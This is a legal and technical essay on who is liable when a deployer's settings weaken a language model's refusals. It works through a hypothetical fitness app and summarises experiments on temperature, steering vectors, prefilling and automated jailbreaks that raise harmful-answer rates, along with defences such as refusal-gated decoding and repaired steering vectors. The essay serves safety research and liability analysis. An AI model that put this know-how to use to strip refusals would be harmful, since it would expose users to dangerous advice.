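# Who is responsible when an AI model's safety depends on settings the deployer chooses

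## The settings a deployer controls and the legal terms needed

Companies that train large language models, which write text one fragment at a time, teach them to refuse some requests, such as those for weapons or dangerous doses of a drug. Whether a model refuses depends on its training and also on settings chosen when it runs, often by a business that had no part in the training. If a changed setting lets a harmful answer through and someone is hurt, either business might have to pay compensation. In the United States, this question falls mostly under tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm, and it is new to the courts. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) dates the first major batch of tort suits over these models to the last few years.

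Suppose a company sells a fitness-coaching app. It licenses a language model from the organisation that trained it and runs the model on rented servers. The replies sound flat, so the company raises the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. The app shows each answer as a card with fixed fields, so the company also adds a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal workings, to push it towards structured output. The company doesn't think either change has anything to do with safety. A few weeks later, a user who has to make a weight class asks how many water pills to take before the weigh-in. The model would have refused at its default settings, but in the app it fills in a card with a dose. The user takes that dose and ends up in hospital.

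### The parties

The organisation that trained the model is the developer, which the EU's AI Act calls the "provider". The fitness company is the deployer because it configures a supplied model and offers it to its own customers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs from the developer through one or more deployers to the user, and then to a "recipient", who is affected by an output but had no part in producing it. If the user had passed the dose on to a training partner, the partner would be a recipient. The partner would not have seen the app's terms of use and would have no contract with anyone in the chain.

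Other businesses can stand between the developer and the deployer. A hosting service runs the model on its machines or rents the machines out, and a reseller passes the deployer's requests on to models that other companies run. These intermediaries can affect what a setting does. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for customers of one such reseller, warns that the model no longer supports temperature and two related settings. A request that includes them still succeeds, but the settings have no effect, so a deployer who missed the notice could wrongly believe they were working.

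*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI system is not a legal person under current tort doctrine, so it cannot be a defendant or pay a victim, and a person or company must bear any responsibility for its output.

### The settings

A model works in tokens, which are fragments of text that Google Cloud estimates at about four characters each. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the software around it picks one. Temperature controls how random that pick is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. As the temperature rises, it picks less probable tokens more often. Two other settings shorten the list of candidates before the pick. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, so a top-k of 1 is also greedy decoding. Top-p keeps tokens from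 the most probable downwards until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. If the three most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.5, only the first two remain.

Sampling settings that make a model's output more varied can also affect whether it refuses a request, even though they don't look like safety controls. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other text, and these settings make it more likely to choose other possible openings instead.

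The fitness company needs a model that still accepts a temperature setting, and some of the newest do not. Google has told customers that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, and that future generations of Gemini will return an error if a request includes them. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, a request must either set temperature to 1.0 or omit it. A deployer that runs the model's files itself can still control these settings, because it also runs the software that picks each token.

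Steering changes a model's internal computation directly. As a model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Steering software adds another list of numbers, a steering vector, to these activations. To build a vector that encourages output in JSON (a standard format for structured data), an engineer can run the same questions with and without an instruction to use JSON, record the activations each time, and take the average difference. Steering used to be laboratory work, but *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a free plug-in for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, that lets whoever runs the server steer through a configuration file. The file specifies the vector, the layers and the strength, and an individual request can override them. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports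 that steering for seemingly harmless purposes, such as JSON output, can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

A system prompt is a simpler setting. It contains standing instructions in ordinary language, which the deployer writes and the model reads before the user's message. Google gives an example that tells the model to output only a translation, with no introductory text. The fitness company could have tried asking for its cards this way before it changed the activations.

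The last kind of setting is a filter, software separate from the model that rates a prompt or response for harmfulness and blocks it above some threshold. Suppliers often let the deployer change the threshold within limits. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* distinguishes built-in protections against severe harms, which nobody can switch off, from further filters that the deployer can adjust. Microsoft lets every customer change the thresholds but requires its approval before a customer turns a filter off. The default is not always the strictest setting. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the additional Gemini filters are off until the deployer turns them on, so a deployer who changes nothing also determines the level of protection, perhaps without knowing it.

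### Configuration is not fine-tuning

All of these are deployment-time settings, and they do not change the model's weights, the numbers that training produces to store its learned behaviour. Fine-tuning does change the weights, because it is additional training, usually on material from one field. A fitness company that fine-tuned its model on ten thousand coaching transcripts would have new weights and arguably a new model.

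The distinction matters because lawyers and policymakers tend to ask whether a business modified a product or merely used it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) draws the same line, covering businesses that change another company's model "via fine-tuning, scaffolding, or other techniques" but not those that use a model as it comes. Setting the temperature looks like use, but adding a steering vector is harder to classify. The vector alters the model's internal computation at every step, which sounds like modification, but it changes no weights, and removing it restores the original model. Legislators use the term "substantial modification" for a change big enough to shift liability from a product's maker to whoever changed it, but they disagree on how to define it.

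Fine-tuning also leaves a file that an expert can examine and test after an accident, while a setting may last for only a single request. If the fitness company didn't log the temperature and steering strength used when the user asked about water pills, nobody may be able to reconstruct the conditions under which the model answered.

### Negligence and product liability

The injured user has two main routes to compensation. The first is a negligence claim, for which the user must show carelessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) says a plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises. Against the deployer, the user would argue that a careful company that changes how its model runs checks whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Against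 the developer, the user would argue that the model should keep refusing such requests under ordinary settings, or that the developer should have warned its customers that it might not.

The first of causation's two parts requires the plaintiff to show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. The example stipulates that the model would have refused at its default settings, but a real plaintiff would have to prove it. Causation could be hard to prove because a model that samples its answers at random may refuse a question nine times and answer it the tenth. The company also changed two settings at once, and either change alone might have been enough to make the model answer.

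The breach must also be a proximate cause, meaning that it led to the injury directly enough. Typically a defendant is liable only for harm it could reasonably have anticipated. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that language models strain this test, because a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce in reply to a new question. The difficulty shrinks if only the general type of harm must be foreseeable, since it is easy to foresee that a fitness app will get questions about risky ways to lose weight. *Acting with AI* replies that foreseeability at this level helps to show that somebody owed a duty of care, but does not settle how to divide fault when several parties could have foreseen the same harm.

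The second route, strict product liability, does not require proof of carelessness. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that restates the common law, endorsed the rule in 1965, and most American states have adopted it. As reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, the rule makes a commercial seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the seller took all possible care and never dealt with the injured person. One reason courts give is that a business can usually bear or insure against such a loss better than the person it injures. The rule applies only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold", and the developer would say that a steered model running at a higher temperature is not what it sold.

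The Institute's 1998 restatement sorts defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a corrupted copy of the weights, which the fitness app did not have. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Here the alternative might be a cap on temperature, or refusal training that holds at every temperature the developer allows. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings. Perhaps the developer's manual described steering but never mentioned refusals. Under the 1998 text, defects are judged as of the time of sale or distribution. That helps a developer whose model refused the question on the day it shipped, though much less if the developer could foresee that customers would raise the temperature. The deployer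 also distributes the finished app, and the user could argue that the app was defective from the start.

All this assumes that a model, or an app built on one, is a product. The restatement's definition, which the American Law Institute quotes in its note on a New Jersey case, covers tangible goods and other items whose distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous". It is disputed whether software that generates advice fits this definition. Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence instead, because it is more flexible for models that can do almost anything. To ease the plaintiff's burden, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety. That inference is weaker when a second company has changed the settings, because the failure alone does not show which company was careless.

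### Dividing the loss

Suppose the user loses $100,000, the figure Nguyen and colleagues use to explain how American courts convert percentages of fault into damages. The user was arguably careless to take an unprescribed dose on an app's advice. Under comparative fault, the court reduces the award by the user's share of the fault, so a user who is 1% at fault recovers $99,000. Under contributory negligence, a harsher rule, the same user recovers nothing. Many states use an intermediate rule that bars recovery once the user's share reaches 50% or 51%.

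The damages must then be split between the companies. Suppose a jury assigns 98% of the fault to the deployer and 1% to the developer. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, so if the deployer is bankrupt, the user collects only $1,000, from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the full $99,000 from either company and would naturally choose the developer. Some states allow joint and several liability only against a defendant with most of the fault.

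A developer that has paid both its own share of the damages and the deployer's can seek contribution, the right to recover the deployer's share. Most states govern contribution by statute, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018). Indemnity shifts the entire loss from one party to another, often because a contract provides for it. Under either, a party can recover only what the company that owes the money is able to pay.

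Nguyen and colleagues suggest that dividing responsibility between developer and deployer is more a matter for contract than for tort, because both are probably corporations that can bargain over the risk. That seems right for two large companies with lawyers, but less convincing for a small app maker that accepts a developer's standard terms. Reed and colleagues observe that deployers are often the smaller and less technically capable party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also points out that a contract divides a loss between deployer and developer but does not settle what the person harmed can collect.

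### Control, knowledge and the cost of prevention

Older disputes over parts, tools and software, under various doctrines, have repeatedly depended on three facts: who controlled the setting, who knew its effect or could easily have learned it, and who could easily have prevented the harm. Reed and colleagues propose nearly the same list for regulators, allocating responsibility by "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". The third fact has the longest history in economics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Steven Shavell's work on accident law for the principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. It adds that where several parties can each reduce the harm, exempting one from liability encourages that party to do too little to prevent it.

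In the fitness case, the deployer chose the temperature and the vector, but the developer decided whether to license a model that people could run this way. Knowledge is more evenly spread. Developers know their models' failure modes but cannot foresee every use, while a deployer knows its use but, as Williams and colleagues point out, may lack the information about the underlying model needed to judge the risk of a change. A deployer can still learn a good deal by testing the configured app with a few hundred dangerous questions before launch. Whether that is a small burden depends on the deployer, and on whether anyone had told it that a formatting change was worth testing for safety.

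Both companies could have prevented the harm. The developer could have tested refusals at several temperatures once and published the results for all its customers, and the deployer could have put a filter between the model and the user. If the developer had known that steering weakens refusals and had not told the deployer, which controlled the steering, a rule based only on knowledge or only on control would excuse one of the two companies.

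## Experiments on sampling and steering settings

In experiments run mostly in 2026 on models that anyone can download, researchers found that both temperature and steering can weaken refusals, by amounts that vary widely from model to model. How much either company in the fitness case could have known depends on these effects.

### How temperature weakens a refusal

Before it writes a token, a model gives every candidate a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

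p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over all the candidates, so the probabilities add up to 1. A larger T shrinks the gaps between the scores and so brings the probabilities closer together.

Suppose the first token of a reply can only be "refuse", with a score of 5, or "comply", with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "refuse" is e^5 / (e^5 + e^2), or 0.95. At a temperature of 2, the scores are halved to 2.5 and 1, so the probability of "refuse" falls to 0.82 and the chance of compliance rises from 5% to 18%. If ten users ask the same question, the chance that at least one gets an answer rises from 38% to 87%.

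Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so "Refuse" stays the most probable token at any temperature, and greedy decoding always picks it. Researchers can therefore use a model's greedy answers as a baseline and count how many of its refusals remain when they raise the temperature.

Real refusals are many tokens long, but the first few matter most, because a model writes each token to fit the ones before it. After an apology, nearly every likely continuation is a refusal. After the first line of a helpful list, the likely continuation is the rest of the list. Xiong and colleagues express this by splitting the probability of a reply into two factors:

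P(reply | request) = P(first k tokens | request) × P(remaining tokens | request, first k tokens)

They call the first factor the "refusal gate". They adopt the hypothesis that safety training mainly affects this factor and has much less effect on the tokens that follow, so that a model that doesn't open with its usual refusal tends to go on to answer.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that refusals begin in very similar ways. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, refused 91 harmful requests from one benchmark under greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with the same few words. At a temperature of 2.0, 43% of its sampled replies to the refused prompts diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. Most of these replies were still refusals, worded differently, since the model kept 93% of its refusals on that benchmark.

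### How many refusals survive

According to Howard and colleagues, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing temperature and similar settings could disrupt the safety training of open models. The 2026 experiment measured this disruption in seven newer open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 2,650 prompts, about half of which a safe model should refuse. The team first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding. It then sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and three automated judges voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

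At a temperature of 2.0, an average of 91.9% of the greedy refusals remained refusals, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across model-benchmark pairs. A deployer with many users should worry more about the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent reply that did not refuse.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 | Temperature 2.0 with gated decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
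| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

The results at temperature 1.0 make a plaintiff's case harder, because many services use that value as their default and every model in the table already lost some refusals there. A user who blames a raised temperature has to show that the model would not have given the answer at the default. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two columns differ by only eight points. The case is much stronger for Llama-3.1-8B, where the share in the table grew about fivefold.

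The losses also seem to cluster on certain prompts. If every refusal had the same 8.1% chance of failing on each try, 57% of refused prompts would fail at least once in ten tries, but the highest measured figure is 38.2%. Garbled text accounts for part of the gap, because the first measure counts it as a lost refusal but the second doesn't count it as a coherent reply. The rest probably comes from prompts that the model only just refuses. A question about water pills, which have ordinary medical uses, is plausibly closer to being answered than a request for a bomb.

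Some lost refusals are improvements, because models sometimes refuse innocent requests that merely sound dangerous. One of the three benchmarks consists largely of prompts that test for this. When the team took prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and ran them again at a temperature of 2.0, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the new answers were harmful. So a company that tried out its livelier app on everyday coaching questions would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

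High temperatures used to be easy to notice because they produced nonsense. With its default sampling settings, Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text in 70.5% of replies at a temperature of 1.5 and in nearly all of them at 2.0. A deployer who saw that would turn the temperature back down. To keep the text readable, Howard and colleagues had to switch that model to a newer method of shortening the candidate list, which adapts to how spread out the probabilities are. Such methods make high temperatures usable, but they also remove the most obvious sign that something has changed.

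### Gated decoding

The same team built refusal-gated decoding, a remedy that takes little extra compute. When a request arrives, the software starts a trial reply by greedy decoding and, after each token, compares it with a list of known refusal openings for that model. If the trial no longer matches any opening, which usually happens within the first few tokens, the software discards it and samples a new reply at the high temperature the deployer chose. If the trial keeps matching, the software finishes it greedily and sends the user that refusal.

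Two features limit the extra computation. The software processes the user's prompt once and reuses the result for both replies. It also abandons most trials early, so a request that the model does not refuse needs only one to three extra tokens on average. A cruder version that completes the whole greedy reply before deciding takes nearly twice as long as ordinary sampling.

At a temperature of 2.0, the gate raised the average share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. It added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time for requests the model did not refuse. At least 98.1% of those requests still got an ordinary high-temperature reply, so the deployer kept the variety it wanted. A second version uses the model's internal activations to predict the trial's outcome before the model generates any tokens, and skips the trial when the prediction is high-confidence. This cut the added time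 to 0.5% or less.

Howard and colleagues tested filters that screen prompts and send suspicious ones to greedy decoding. Two of these filters preserved a similar share of refusals but diverted more of the prompts the model would have answered anyway, up to 77% on one benchmark.

This is useful evidence for a plaintiff who must point to a reasonable alternative design, since the gate removes most of the danger for little money and keeps the product appealing. It would count for less in a case about a model released before anyone had published the method, although a simple cap on temperature was already available. Only the party running the software that picks tokens can install the gate, and that party may be the developer, a hosting service or the deployer.

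The gate preserves only the refusals the model would have made under greedy decoding, so it adds no protection where the greedy answer is already harmful. It also detects refusals by their wording, and on Qwen2.5-7B it missed about a fifth of them. In most of those cases, ordinary sampling still produced a refusal.

### Models that reason first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the sampling settings of two small models of this kind from DeepSeek's R1 series. They asked each model the same harmful questions five times and measured the share of questions for which all five replies were safe. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that share fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.

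Changing top-p and top-k made little difference, which the formula alone would not predict. In the two-token example at T = 2, a top-p of 0.8 would remove "comply" from the list. But these two models were already weak at refusing, so harmful openings were probably among their most probable choices, which neither setting would remove. A model that refuses firmly might respond differently to these settings. Even so, a deployer can't count on a low top-p to offset a high temperature, because most of the models that Howard and colleagues tested had both top-p and top-k limits in force and still lost refusals.

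Reasoning can also be a setting. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three R1 models with reasoning on and off and found poor safety only when it was on. Jiang and colleagues likewise got the safest behaviour from R1 models by forcing them to skip reasoning. A deployer would normally switch reasoning on to get better answers, without considering how it affects refusals.

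Chen and colleagues also propose training the model to decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason, which only someone who can retrain the model could do. On six models, this training cut the success rate of one automated attack from between 44% and 69% to less than 4%.

### Steering for harmless purposes

Steering changes the scores themselves. If h is the list of activations at some layer, v the steering vector and α its strength, the software replaces h with

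h' = h + αv

and the model carries on from there. With α at zero nothing changes, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

Xiong and colleagues built two kinds of vector entirely from harmless material. They made the first, for JSON output, by applying the averaging method described earlier to 400 questions. The second was meant to stop needless refusals. To make it, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply, then found the main direction that separates the two kinds of opening. Adding the vector pushes the model towards helpful replies.

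Both steering vectors had their intended effects. The table compares the gain on harmless requests with the change in each model's refusal rate on harmful ones, as scored by two automated judges.

| Model | Purpose of the vector | Gain on harmless requests | Harmful requests refused, first judge | Harmful requests refused, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Fewer needless refusals | Needless refusals 9% → 6% | 85% → 79% | 90% → 83% |
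| Llama-2-7B | Valid JSON | Valid output 61% → 74% | 85% → 75% | 90% → 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fewer needless refusals | Needless refusals 2% → 0% | 25% → 11% | 86% → 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | Valid JSON | Valid output 63% → 69% | 25% → 23% | 86% → 83% |
| Gemma-7B | Fewer needless refusals | Needless refusals 18% → 1% | 85% → 53% | 90% → 68% |
| Gemma-7B | Valid JSON | Valid output 69% → 81% | 85% → 70% | 90% → 85% |

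Refusals of harmful requests fell in every row. The trade-off was very poor for Llama-3-8B, because the vector removed needless refusals that affected 2% of harmless prompts, but it also removed nearly two thirds of the refusals of harmful requests by the second judge's count.

In a separate test, the researchers put 400 harmful requests to each model in plain words and measured the attack success rate, the share that got a harmful answer. The vector for reducing needless refusals raised Llama-3-8B's rate from 2% to 38.5%, or from 8 requests to 154. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's from zero to 11.5%. These plain requests are the closest match to the fitness case, because the user there asked a question without trying to trick the app.

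Steering also helps users who try to trick a model. An automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful request succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the other vector. Two weaker attacks also did better against the steered model, though the team tried them on only 50 requests.

### Why an unrelated vector affects refusals

A little algebra shows how a formatting vector could do this. Suppose there is a direction r in the model's activations such that the model is more likely to refuse when the product r·h is large. After steering, that product becomes

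r·h' = r·h + α(r·v)

If v points even slightly against r, the second term is negative and refusals weaken, whatever the engineer built v to do. Xiong and colleagues found signs of such a shift in a two-dimensional plot of one model's activations, where either vector moved about 60% of harmful prompts to the side where harmless prompts lie. They caution that such a plot is only illustrative.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They estimated r for each model by subtracting its average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. They also built vectors for nine traits, such as flattering the user or being open to new experience, and steered each model towards and away from each trait. They gave the steered models 100 harmful requests, both plainly worded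 and inside two simple, fixed jailbreak templates.

The effect of steering on the attack success rate ranged from a 57-point increase to a 50-point decrease. A trait's name was a poor predictor of whether the rate would rise or fall. Steering towards flattery made the models more willing to answer, as one might guess, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them safer. Steering towards opposing gay and transgender rights also made them safer, apparently because the models then refused more of everything, including harmless questions.

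A vector's direction predicted its effect much better. For each vector, the team measured its cosine similarity to r, which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Under one of the jailbreak wordings, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variance in the vectors' effects for five of the six models, but almost none for the smallest. With plain requests, it explained between 61% and 92%. Each regression uses only nine points, one for each trait, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

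In the paper's most striking result, steering Qwen2.5-14B towards a trait called self-awareness raised the success rate on plain requests from 4% to 42%. However, according to the paper, shifts without a jailbreak are usually under 15 points. These can both be true only if the 38-point jump, which concerns one model and one trait, is an extreme case. Averaged over all traits and strengths, the shift on plain requests was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, depending on the model.

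Two of the same researchers later steered Qwen2.5-14B again. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports a rise of only 5.2 points on plain requests at the strongest setting. That figure seems to be an average over three traits, including self-awareness. If one trait had produced a 38-point rise and the other two had no effect, the average would still have been about 13 points. The later study used a different judge, which may explain some of the gap. A court or regulator should take the few-point average as typical of trait vectors and treat 42% as a warning about outliers. Vectors that target refusals themselves can have a much larger effect, as Llama-3-8B's 36-point rise shows.

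The effects of steering and temperature can also compound. If a vector lowers the score of "refuse" from 5 to 4 in the two-token example, steering alone reduces the probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.88, doubling the temperature alone reduces it to 0.82, and doing both reduces it to 0.73. If a stronger vector pushed the score below 2, "comply" would become the most probable token and even greedy decoding would pick it. The gate would then have no greedy refusal to preserve unless it generated its trial reply without the vector, which Howard and colleagues did not test. They also did not raise the temperature of a steered model, and Li and colleagues steered under greedy decoding. Neither experiment therefore shows what happens to a real model when a deployer makes both changes at once, as the fitness company did.

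### Repairing a steering vector

If the harm comes from the part of v that overlaps with r, an engineer could subtract that part and keep the rest. With r scaled to length 1, the repaired vector is

v' = v − (v·r)r

Li and colleagues tried removing the overlap with r and found that it helped only a little. In the five larger models, it reduced the average shift in attack success by about 15% to 25%, even though the overlap predicts the damage well. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, of which r is only one, and that later layers may restore what was subtracted.

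Li and Kasneci therefore use an optimiser to search for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful prompts. The search requires that the vector keep its intended effect and that the model not start refusing more harmless requests. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three traits and seven conditions (plain requests and six jailbreaks).

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | After subtracting the overlap with r | After removing the learned direction |
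|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The learned repair left two of the models safer than they were without steering. On average, the repaired vectors kept 88% of their intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly over 100% on the other two models. The repair also remained effective against three kinds of jailbreak that were not used in the optimisation. One small drawback was that, with one repaired vector, false refusals of borderline harmless prompts were 3.2 points higher than without steering. The search needed a few thousand example prompts and 90 minutes to two hours on a single data-centre chip, which a company that already runs its own model could afford.

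Xiong and colleagues also found an even simpler fix. They rebuilt their vector for reducing needless refusals, using 50 innocent instructions paired with helpful openings and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. On Llama-3-8B, plain harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time without steering in this run, 36% with the original vector and 5% with the new one. Needless refusals still fell, from 2% to 1%. The fix needs just 50 extra examples, but the team tested it on only one model.

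None of these repairs has been tested on a JSON vector, the kind the fitness company used. An engineer there would have had to try one and measure the result.

### How far the results carry

All the models in the main experiments are open and fairly small, from about 2 to 32 billion weights, and some are old, such as Llama-2 from 2023. The leading commercial models are far larger and have had more safety training, so these results are weak evidence about them. But greater size does not necessarily protect a model. Li and colleagues found that larger Qwen models were more sensitive to steering under jailbreaks than smaller ones. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) sharply raised harmful answers on the newer Qwen3.5-27B, though with vectors derived from deliberately bad training data. Small open models are also the ones a small deployer is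 most likely to run on rented servers with full control of the settings, so the evidence applies better to the fitness company than to a customer of a large hosted service.

The judges are a bigger weakness. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, one judge put Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests at 25% before any steering, and the other put it at 86%. Steering lowered the rate under both judges, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Howard and colleagues compared their panel of judges with three people on 50 replies, and the two groups matched on 45. The panel labelled the other five as refusals, while most of the people did not. If this pattern held generally, the true loss of refusals could be somewhat larger than reported. Howard and colleagues also cut every reply off at 128 tokens and switched off reasoning where a model had it, which a real deployer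 may not do.

The prompts come from public benchmarks, which lean towards crime, weapons, fraud and hate. The danger in a question about water pills before a weigh-in is less obvious. An expert witness could use these papers to show that temperature and steering can remove a refusal, but showing that they did so in the fitness app would require rerunning the user's question many times, with and without the company's changes.

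### What a deployer could have found out

A setting's effect on safety is hard to predict from its purpose. A deployer would have no obvious reason to expect a JSON vector to make a model less careful with drugs. Ordinary quality checks don't reveal the effect either. In most of the cases that Li and colleagues checked, steering moved scores on general-knowledge tests by less than five points. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison of answers to harmless questions, an automated grader preferred the models steered against needless refusals. The fitness company could have tested its cards thoroughly and measured a real improvement in the app without learning that the model had become less careful.

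The company would have learned more from a direct test. Xiong and colleagues advise running safety tests with and without the vector before release, and again whenever the vector, its layers or its strength changes. The smaller the effect, the more questions the test needs. If a vector makes a model answer 11.5% of harmful requests, as the JSON vector did with Llama-2-7B, 100 harmful questions would produce about a dozen bad answers, and the chance of seeing none is negligible. If the true rate is 1%, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the same 100 questions would produce no bad answers, and the company would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a raised temperature, the company should also ask each question several times, because the model may answer a prompt it refused earlier.

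On this evidence, a deployer could hardly have predicted the effect of its vector by reasoning alone, but an afternoon of testing could have revealed a large effect. It is harder to say whether a careful company would have thought to test. Before 2026 there was little published reason to suspect a formatting vector. There is now a good deal, so developers and deployers both have less excuse for not testing. A developer can test temperature before any customer arrives, because it is a single number with a limited range and refusals can be measured across all of it. A steering vector can't be tested until somebody builds it, and in the fitness case the deployer built it, so the deployer had the first chance to test it.

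## Which settings developers expose, fix or switch off

A deployer can change only the settings that a developer leaves open, so developers allocate much of the responsibility before anyone signs a contract or goes to court. A developer that runs its own model decides which settings customers can change through its API, the interface their software uses to send requests and receive replies. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control which settings people change once they download them.

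### Settings that developers have removed

Anthropic removed customers' control over sampling in its Claude models in stages. In 2025, it told customers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic applied the same rule to Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which also warn that these settings can cause errors on Haiku 5.5, released in October. The newest models keep the restriction, and the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out all three settings.

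The release notes that announce the rule give no reason for it, and Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 treats it as a matter of compatibility. Neither presents it as a safety measure, although temperature affects refusals. Most of Anthropic's programming libraries still include the three fields for older models, so a customer's code can look correct until the API rejects the request.

The rule changes who could be at fault, whatever the motive for it. A deployer that uses Opus 4.7 directly cannot raise the temperature, so it cannot have caused an injury that way. If the sampling settings made the model answer a question it usually refuses, the developer chose those settings.

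Anthropic has also removed prefilling from its newest models. Prefilling lets the deployer write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. A company that wanted cards could have used prefilling to start every answer with the card's first field. But if refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens, as Xiong and colleagues suppose, a prefilled opening skips the point at which the model would have refused. Prefilling may therefore be more dangerous than a high temperature, which only makes an unusual opening more likely.

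The fitness company could still get its cards. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* directs customers who need valid JSON to structured outputs, a feature that makes the reply follow a layout the customer specifies. A deployer that can get its format this way has less excuse for building a steering vector. It would still need to check that the layout leaves room for a refusal, since a card with a required "dose" field might not.

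OpenAI's reasoning models have similar limits. A customer who asked a GPT-5 model for a temperature of 0.1 got an error because the model supported only the default of 1, according to *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's user forum. GPT-5.2 is an exception, according to another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, because it accepts temperature and top-p if the customer sets its reasoning effort to "none". This exception seems not to extend to the later GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning effort levels run only from "low" to "max" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The reseller APIYI tells customers who move to Astra through the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces to remove temperature from their requests.

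### Settings that do not do what the deployer thinks

A deployer who gets an error message at least learns that a setting doesn't work. OpenRouter silently drops the three sampling settings on Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, so a company that set the temperature to zero to keep refusals firm would not get greedy decoding. If the company tested the finished app, it would still be measuring the model's real behaviour, even if it was wrong about the settings.

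Resellers can also start applying a setting they previously ignored. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored the reasoning-effort field in requests to Claude models. It then began passing the value on to Claude 4.6 and newer models. A deployer whose requests already included that field could have seen the model's behaviour change that day without editing its own code.

Sometimes an intermediary chooses a setting's value itself. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, Cursor admits that its software was still sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 through Amazon's cloud. The model rejected those requests, so the mistake posed no danger. On a model that accepts temperature, the same mistake would have applied a value the customer never chose. The intermediary would then have controlled the setting and been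 the party most likely to know its value.

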